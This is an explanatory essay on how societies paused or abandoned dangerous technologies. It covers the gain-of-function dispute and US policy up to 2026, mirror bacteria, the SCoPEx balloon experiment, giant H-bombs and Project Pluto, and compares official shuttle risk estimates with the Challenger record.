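Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, and virologists or the US government have stopped some of it three times since 2012. The first stop was voluntary, the second cut off federal money for three years, and the third, ordered in May 2025, was still in force in mid-November 2026. The first two led to new rules and an official estimate of the risk, but the work resumed without any agreement on how likely a disaster was. Critics feared a pandemic that would kill millions of people, or even more than a billion. Unlike the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, the critics and defenders of this research had figures to work from, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million even though both sides started from the same American accident records.

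### Bird flu in ferrets

By September 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That month Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version that spread among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result by a different method. Both groups wanted to learn which genetic changes would let the virus spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the changes in Fouchier's virus had all appeared in wild strains, though not all in the same one, so a similar virus might have been evolving naturally.

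The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both groups to delay publishing their papers. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that its members feared someone could use the details to make a weapon. The board first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that this proved unworkable, and the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. They chose full publication, and both papers appeared in 2012.

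In early 2012, an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted until January 2013. In February, the US government released two policy documents on research with certain dangerous pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The pause gave officials time to write rules, but by the time they released them, the viruses had already been made and the papers describing them were public.

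### A stop on federal money

The next pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had let anthrax bacteria out of a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing they were dead, and had sent out a flu sample without knowing it was contaminated with a deadly bird flu. In October 2014 the White House halted funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The halt at first covered 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS.

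The pause was to last until the advisory board worked out what rules should replace it. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to analyse the risks and benefits. Meanwhile, scientists on each side published their own estimates.

### Two answers from the same accidents

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had already argued with Alison Galvani that such experiments were hard to defend ethically. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they applied the Nuremberg Code, the standard for medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War. It permits risks to human life only if the benefits are large enough and nobody can get them more safely. Later in 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk as

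expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

CDC records from 2004 to 2010 included four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. (One laboratory operating for one year is a laboratory-year.) That is about one infection per 500 laboratory-years, or 0.002. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the chance of wider spread to be between 5% and 60%, so the annual chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic was

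0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, up to 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world's seven billion people and killed 1% of them would cause about 17 million deaths. One that infected a third and killed 60% would cause 1.4 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby arrived at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each laboratory-year. (A summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research* puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but the expected figure of 2,000 requires about 20 million.)

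Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* in January 2015 that these were the odds for an ordinary laboratory, not for his. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the starting risk below one in 70,000 per worker per year. His staff worked in pairs, handled the viruses through gloves in airtight cabinets, and received both a matching vaccine and antiviral drugs after any exposure. He multiplied in a reduction for each precaution:

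1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million

Fouchier estimated that the laboratory, with ten workers, would have less than one infection every million years. He then divided the 5% to 60% chance of spread by 100 because treated workers would give off less virus, by another 100 because they would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. This gave less than one spreading infection every 33 billion years. He called the risk "negligible" and noted that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

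Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) contested every step. The table shows how much each step lowers the risk compared with their estimate.

| Fouchier's step | Lowers the risk by a factor of about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per worker | 14 | A record without infections doesn't prove a low rate |
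| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Fouchier had no data for this number |
| Vaccination | 3 | Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Many of those workers also had prompt treatment |
| Less virus given off | 100 | The true factor is probably 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | It fails if nobody notices the infection |
| Adaptation to ferrets | 2 | It conflicts with the reason for the experiments |

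The factors multiply to about 40 million. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's odds imply only about 0.04 expected deaths a year, a risk that even Kent might have called negligible.

The evidence for Fouchier's starting rate is weaker than it looks. If no accident has happened in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is about 0.15%, only slightly lower than the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. There had also been viral accidents in other countries. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. And many people with permission to enter an American laboratory seldom did, so counting them made the work look safer. Lipsitch and Inglesby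 preferred a record from NIH's infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, more than 600 times Fouchier's starting rate.

The two factors of 100 matter most. Quarantine helps only if someone notices the exposure, and investigators could not find a direct cause for most past laboratory infections. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, even a perfect quarantine could reduce the overall risk at most tenfold. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but neither the drugs nor the quarantine would work against an infection that nobody noticed. In the CDC incidents, the material had left the containment laboratory, so precautions there could not protect the people who handled it next.

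Suppose there were a 1% chance that accidents could bypass Fouchier's precautions, and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applied if they could. Under Ord's formula, that possibility alone would add one in a million to the annual risk, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's total. The 1% is only an illustration, but the CDC incidents make it hard to argue for a much smaller chance.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's own range is also questionable, especially at the top, where 1.4 million expected deaths requires pessimistic values for both the spread and the death rate. Fouchier argued that the 60% death rate for H5N1 was too high because mild cases go unrecorded, though Lipsitch and Inglesby saw little evidence of many such cases. They also conceded that his laboratory deserved some credit for its precautions, and left impartial assessors to decide how much. *Containing the accidental laboratory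 escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 people in the CDC records who caught an infection, at any biosafety level, passed it on. That is mildly reassuring, but 11 cases are too few to rule out a 5% chance of spread, and nobody had made most of those germs more contagious.

### If the ferrets mislead

The smallest factor in the table concerns whether a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among people. Fouchier doubted that it would, although Lipsitch and Inglesby quoted him as having earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If his later view was right, the experiments were safer, but they were also a poor guide to which wild viruses threatened people.

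Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the case where only a quarter of the strains produced by these experiments would be dangerous in humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, and they thought even that was exceptionally high. But three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be about strains that were harmless to people, and health officials would pursue them needlessly. CDC scientists had sent teams to Cambodia because of mutations identified in the ferret work, and nobody knew whether the strains there were more dangerous than average.

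Fouchier answered that animal experiments still teach basic biology, provided that researchers check the results before applying them to humans. This is a fair defence of the experiments' scientific value but a weaker justification for their risk, because both groups had originally promised better surveillance.

He also pointed out that natural flu pandemics had arrived about every 30 years, so the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Kent's objection to the "asteroid test" for colliders applies here too, because the risk of a natural pandemic doesn't justify adding an avoidable risk from laboratories.

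### What Gryphon found

Gryphon's estimate was much closer to the critics'. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance that an American accident with this kind of research would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Even the lower figure is over half a million times Fouchier's, though his estimate was for one laboratory and Gryphon's was for all American laboratories doing this research. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure for a single laboratory was about the same as Gryphon's for all of them.

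Gryphon thought that deliberate misuse was about as serious a danger as accidents, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles the risk to include it. The paper then multiplies by four, assuming that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. The one-quarter share is a rough guess, and the figures for misuse are less well supported than those for accidents, which draw on a record of past accidents.

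Gryphon also estimated that an escape of an ordinary, unmodified flu strain could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Combining those tolls with its odds for an American accident gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. A complete three-year halt to the American research would therefore have prevented 240 to 240,000 expected deaths, if laboratories did not do the same experiments later. The actual pause prevented fewer, because NIH exempted almost half the projects and work funded elsewhere could continue. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* counts 14 laboratories worldwide that in 2017, the pause's last year, were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals.

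The pauses also delayed useful research, and that harm is harder to measure in the same units. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, had to stop developing a MERS infection in mice for testing vaccines and drugs. NIH exempted this kind of work within a few months, while other projects waited the full three years. Baric's case shows that a rule about dangerous experiments can also delay the search for treatments.

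Gryphon's staff also had trouble with the evidence. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked on the analysis, called for basic research on laboratory safety. Better accident data would have narrowed the dispute between Fouchier and his critics more than any further argument about the ferret experiments.

### Reviews that few people could see

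The White House issued guidance for a new review system in January 2017. That December, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted the system and NIH lifted the pause. A panel now had to review any proposal for research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more contagious or deadly before NIH could fund it. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well, a test close to the one Lipsitch and Galvani had proposed.

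Critics complained that they could not see how the panel reached its decisions. The rules also did not cover some experiments without federal funding. This gap became public in October 2022, when Boston University faced criticism over a study of the COVID-19 virus. University officials said the rules did not apply to the study because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

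Another weakness of the rules was their emphasis on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect. The COVID-19 virus kills a small share but spreads so easily that it caused a global disaster. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that the federal advisory board proposed extending reviews to such pathogens and also discussed software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

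In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy, which gave extra attention to extinct pathogens and to threats to plants and animals. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects. Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

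### The order of May 2025

The order required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until a new policy was in place. Lipsitch supported it cautiously. Other scientists thought the wording was so broad that it could stop useful, low-risk work.

By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Most of these studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system. NIH's reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis projects safe, but its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added them to the list. He also told the White House of 172 more awards that might be suspended.

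Treatment Action Group had an obvious interest in restoring the grants, but its complaint is persuasive. The case for stopping the flu experiments rested on the danger of a new pandemic that nobody could contain, whereas the tuberculosis bacterium is already widespread and kills more than a million people a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation gives no comparable reason to stop routine studies of its drug resistance. The American Society for Microbiology and 39 other organisations told NIH's director in a letter that the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

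The replacement policy was due in 2025 but did not appear until July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial chance of producing any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Federally funded experiments of these kinds have therefore gone from paused to banned. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can go ahead if a single independent body finds that the ban does not cover it. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

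NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. ASM objected that the policy would make outbreaks harder to fight. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the aim was to discourage all infectious disease research. Even Lipsitch said that the ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

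The text supports his claim. Serious harm can mean either an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals or lost trade in a farm commodity. According to a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical treatments, but it doesn't explain how. Depending on how strict they are, reviewers could use these definitions to ban many of the suspended tuberculosis studies or to approve nearly all of them.

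The policy only partly closes the gap that the Boston University study exposed. Institutions that take federal life-science money must now check all their research and report privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but banning that work would require new legislation. Purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, can also still receive federal money unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern.

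Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to tell institutions how to comply, though another passage in the policy gives them two more months. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to 16 November, still showed the projects as paused more than a year after NIH had stopped them.

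## Which technologies were given up before they were built or used?

The American policy of July 2026 that cut off federal money for dangerous pathogen research also covers mirror organisms, which do not exist. Biologists had already stopped trying to build them because they feared a global catastrophe. Giving up a technology for this reason seems to be very rare. Harvard dropped an outdoor test of solar geoengineering after years of public opposition, and the American military gave up a 10,000-megaton bomb and a nuclear-powered cruise missile mainly because other weapons did the job better.

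### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. By itself it would work much like an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms might fail to recognise, attack or digest it, because these processes depend largely on the shape of its molecules.

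*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) described the danger. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. But experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that help immune cells identify an invader, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked and kill their host. Outside the body, viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to feed on them. The mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and expose people, animals and crops repeatedly.

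Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. They gave no probability, so nobody can calculate expected deaths as Kent did for the colliders. They argued from a plausible mechanism and the difficulty of undoing a mistake. They thought weakened strains, the main safeguard adopted at Asilomar, would not be enough, because the bacteria might evolve a way around the weakness and other people could deliberately remove it. Drugs and resistant crops would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

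The 38 authors included researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue that goal and that funders refuse to pay for it. But they supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces the idea that mirror life might be dangerous to a warning in *Science* in 1992. Funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported work towards mirror biological systems anyway. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The 2024 warning had more effect, probably because it came with a 300-page technical report and the signatures of people who were giving up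 their own ambition.

Two researchers wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, though they could not know about secret work. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in declaring that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. This is a conditional pause, though the condition may never be met.

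Scientists and officials met again in Paris, Manchester and Washington in 2025, and planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics open to misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, said he was disappointed that no major scientific body had adopted one. The American funding ban followed in July 2026, but it does not bind private funders or other countries.

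### How sure is the danger, and where should research stop?

Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND on 17 November, estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years. Matthew Nicotra and his co-authors on the *Science* warning had already given the same range. Nicotra also worked on the RAND guide, so its estimate adds little independent support.

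Some experts are not persuaded by the warning about mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one said the threat deserved no concern because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. That hardly answers a warning meant to prompt an early decision. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, made the better objection that nobody knows whether mirror organisms could survive or compete outside very controlled conditions.

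Computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would evade the immune system. Fady wants laboratories to test this, which they could do with mirror molecules alone.

People disagree much more about related research than about mirror bacteria themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* criticizes the warning for saying little about where acceptable research ends. Someone could read a ban as allowing every preparatory step until making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, or as forbidding anything that might ever help make one, which would include much of biochemistry. Two of the article's five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the warning, according to the list of names in *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*.

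The main dispute is over a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in every cell. It might make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it could also bring mirror life closer. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, though he could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the Washington meeting, records similar disagreements. At the meeting, which did not try to reach a consensus, one speaker suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, another that large technical hurdles might remain even after one was made, and a third that it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk. A ban on mirror bacteria would hurt hardly anyone, but a strict rule on mirror ribosomes could hurt anyone hoping to sell mirror drugs.

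### The balloon that never flew

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the stratosphere like those from a volcanic eruption. Critics fear it could damage the ozone layer and disrupt ecosystems. If people came to depend on it and then stopped suddenly, the warming it had been offsetting would return within years.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was far too small to do any of this. Frank Keutsch and David Keith planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. The Keutsch Group chose a balloon with propellers over an aircraft partly because it would disturb less air, and the researchers hoped to follow that air for more than 24 hours.

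A balloon flight planned for June 2021 in northern Sweden was meant only to test the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, and Kahn and Levien (2021) reported in The Harvard Crimson that the researchers had postponed the flight. An outside committee that Harvard had set up in 2019 to advise on the experiment recommended suspending any flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people. The Keutsch Group agreed, and the balloon never flew.

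The SCoPEx team suspended work in August 2023, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment on 18 March 2024. The university's statement, Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, does not mention danger as a reason. Scientific American quoted Keutsch as saying it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, wrote that the team never ran a field test because of opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. ETC Group (2024), which had campaigned against the project for years, claimed a victory.

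Public objection seems to have been the main reason SCoPEx stopped, and the advisory committee gave that objection practical force. It is less clear why Keutsch gave up altogether in 2024, after three years without a flight. Estimated danger had little to do with the halt, because opponents mostly feared what the experiment might lead to. Harvard continued its wider research programme on solar geoengineering, so it did not abandon the technology.

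The economist Gernot Wagner, who had helped to run that programme, warned in Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (2024) that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for "irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". He had some grounds for this, since in 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking official approval. The Mexican government then said it would ban such experiments. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025. In California, the city of Alameda stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in 2024, even though the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk. In 2025, by contrast, a British government research agency announced funding for several small outdoor experiments.

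### A bomb to contaminate the Earth

In July 1954 Edward Teller, who had first raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere, told advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore was working on a 10,000-megaton bomb. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the meeting's minutes, quoted in Wellerstein's *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (2012), one adviser was shocked and thought the bomb "would contaminate the earth". The advisers' chairman, Isidor Rabi, called it an "advertising stunt" and advised the others not to take it too seriously.

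Work continued despite their alarm. According to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), Livermore spent several more years on a 1,000-megaton device meant to set off the larger one, and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place, and censors have blacked out almost every word of the reports that might explain why. In 1958 the Air Force asked about bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that using one might be feasible but was not desirable, since lethal radioactivity might drift beyond the enemy's borders and even a test might be impractical. Fear of the effects clearly influenced this conclusion, though the planners were judging the bomb's usefulness rather than the morality of building it.

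Very large bombs also waste much of their energy. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. Going from 10 megatons to 100 multiplies the distance by about 2.2 and the area by about 4.6, while the bomb becomes roughly ten times as heavy. Ten separate 10-megaton bombs would therefore devastate more than twice the area of a single 100-megaton bomb. (Wellerstein writes that the bigger bomb is only a little more than twice as damaging as one of the smaller ones, which is true of the distance but not of the area.)

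Interest in giant bombs revived after the Soviet Union announced a 100-megaton design in 1961, and in March 1963 the Pentagon formally asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. That year's Limited Test Ban Treaty made such weapons much harder to develop, because it banned tests in the atmosphere and nobody could contain so large a fireball underground. Wellerstein concludes that the two countries gave up giant bombs because they were hard to use, not because anyone objected to the destruction they would cause. The American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons, twice the power of Teller's bomb, so giving up that bomb hardly reduced the damage a war could do.

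In 1956 Soviet weapons scientists had a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons ready, but officials postponed the test because nobody could reliably predict the blast and fallout. The government later had the bomb dismantled, and only its enormous casing survived. In 1961 designers came across the casing while planning a smaller experiment, and its size apparently inspired them to attempt a 100-megaton bomb.

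Andrei Sakharov, who led that project, had calculated that every megaton exploded, even by a "clean" bomb, would eventually kill about 6,600 people through radioactive carbon in the air, so the test would have killed 660,000 at full power. He cut the power to 50 megatons, which also greatly reduced the other fallout. By his calculation, the test would still cause about 330,000 deaths over the next 8,000 years, more than five times the highest figure Kent derived from the bounds on Brookhaven's collider. Unlike Kent, Sakharov expected these deaths to happen. He went ahead because he hoped that a record explosion would be the last one in the atmosphere.

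### The missile nobody needed

Project Pluto got much further than Teller's bomb. Its engineers built a nuclear ramjet, an engine that takes in air at high speed, heats it with a reactor and blasts it out of the back. An unmanned missile with this engine would have carried nuclear bombs at three times the speed of sound, low enough to fly under enemy air defences. The reactor ran at full power in Nevada in May 1964. On 1 July, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force cancelled the project, which had cost $260 million.

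Project Pluto's missile was given up partly because it would have deafened, flattened and irradiated people along its path, some of them in allied countries, and because ballistic missiles could already do its job (Nevada National Security Site, 2023). Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that the weapon seemed too provocative. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* also mentions the expense and unanswered questions about what would happen if a missile went out of control.

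Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), written just before the nuclear ramjet project was cancelled, describes an argument over money and purpose. Flight tests would have cost between $200 million and $500 million. The House Appropriations Committee saw no reason to continue without a military requirement for the engine, and left $1 million to put the project into storage. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered new strategic weapons unnecessary because he expected existing missiles to remain safe from attack for many years. The magazine also reported that the engine's radioactive exhaust would pose no hazard to people on the ground.

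The missile therefore seems to have been given up mainly because it had no military use. The danger to allies made it easier to reject, but that might not have been enough if ballistic missiles had failed. In 2018 Russia announced its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, which President Putin presented as a way around American missile defences.

### The price of giving up early

Mirror life is the only one of these technologies that people gave up chiefly for fear of catastrophe, and they lost little by doing so. Adamala and colleagues judged the benefits of mirror bacteria to be limited, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. No company had a product to withdraw. Some of the researchers did give up a goal they had pursued for years, but the gene splicers of 1974 gave up experiments they could have done that week. This difference matters when counting cases of restraint,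 as the scholar Matthijs Maas and the research group AI Impacts have done, because the two sacrifices were not equal.

Stopping a technology early can still be very effective. James Smith, who directs a fund set up to discuss the risks of mirror life, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost of creating it at $500 million to $1 billion. Few organisations could pay for that, so most attempts would be blocked if the main funders refused, and NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders restrict the money together. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and open it to more people. Governments would then need laws that also bind people who don't depend on grants. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe finds that many of those involved think it is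 too early to act, and wants them to decide now which signs would show that it is time.

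## How did official odds of rare disasters compare with what happened?

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium or exploded a 10,000-megaton bomb, so the warnings about them remain untested. Space shuttles and nuclear reactors ran long enough to test their official odds. NASA's managers underestimated the risk of losing a shuttle by a factor of more than a thousand, while its engineers came close. The best-known estimate for reactors was too low by a factor of perhaps four to ten. These disasters were all regional or smaller. The two shuttle accidents killed 14 people, and only Chernobyl might count as a catastrophe, depending on disputed estimates of the cancers it will cause.

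### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 official report on the loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

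The managers had better evidence than they used. Solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about once in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk per launch. NASA officials answered that the record came from unmanned rockets. They wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

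Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* connects some of these numbers with the plutonium-powered Galileo probe, for which NASA had to estimate the odds of a launch accident. The first study found that boosters failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that these rates had no quantitative justification. A separate analysis by NASA's Johnson Space Center used 1 in 100,000.

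The table compares six figures with the 135 flights the shuttles eventually made. Two of the figures come from Feynman and four from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

| Source of the estimate | Odds of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
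| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers, before *Challenger* | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| NASA's partial analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Actual record, 1981–2011 | 1 in 68 | 2 |

If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. On the engineers' figure, it was 39%. Two accidents are enough to reject the managers' figure, though too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 35 from one of 1 in 131.

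The early flights were more dangerous than the 30-year average. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper report on NASA's recalculation of the risk, which used everything engineers had learned since the first launch. It put the odds of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. (Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight.) So even the engineers may have been too optimistic by a factor of ten. But with those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a disaster, so either it was lucky or the recalculation was somewhat too pessimistic.

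### The evening before Challenger

The Thiokol engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch had no estimate of the probability of failure. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time, and hot gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F. According to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned NASA in a conference call that cold, stiff rubber might seal the joint too slowly. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F, and Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more.

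Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately for about thirty minutes. One of them, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection because nobody could prove that the motor would fail. He later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

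That evening the company's engineers had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas normally the company had to show that a flight was safe. This is the reverse of what Price recommends when an error could kill people. The demand was also impossible to meet, because an engineer who thinks a launch has a one-in-ten chance of disaster expects it to succeed and so can't prove that it will fail. The officials with final authority over the launch didn't hear of the dispute because a manager at NASA's Marshall center decided not to tell them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

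The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that managers had knowingly broken the rules. In Jones's summary of her work, they followed NASA's procedures, which had come to treat damaged O-rings as normal because earlier flights had survived the damage. Feynman gives the example of a flight on which hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, which officials called a safety factor of three. He compares this to a bridge beam that has cracked a third of the way through. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the crack is evidence that they misunderstood something.

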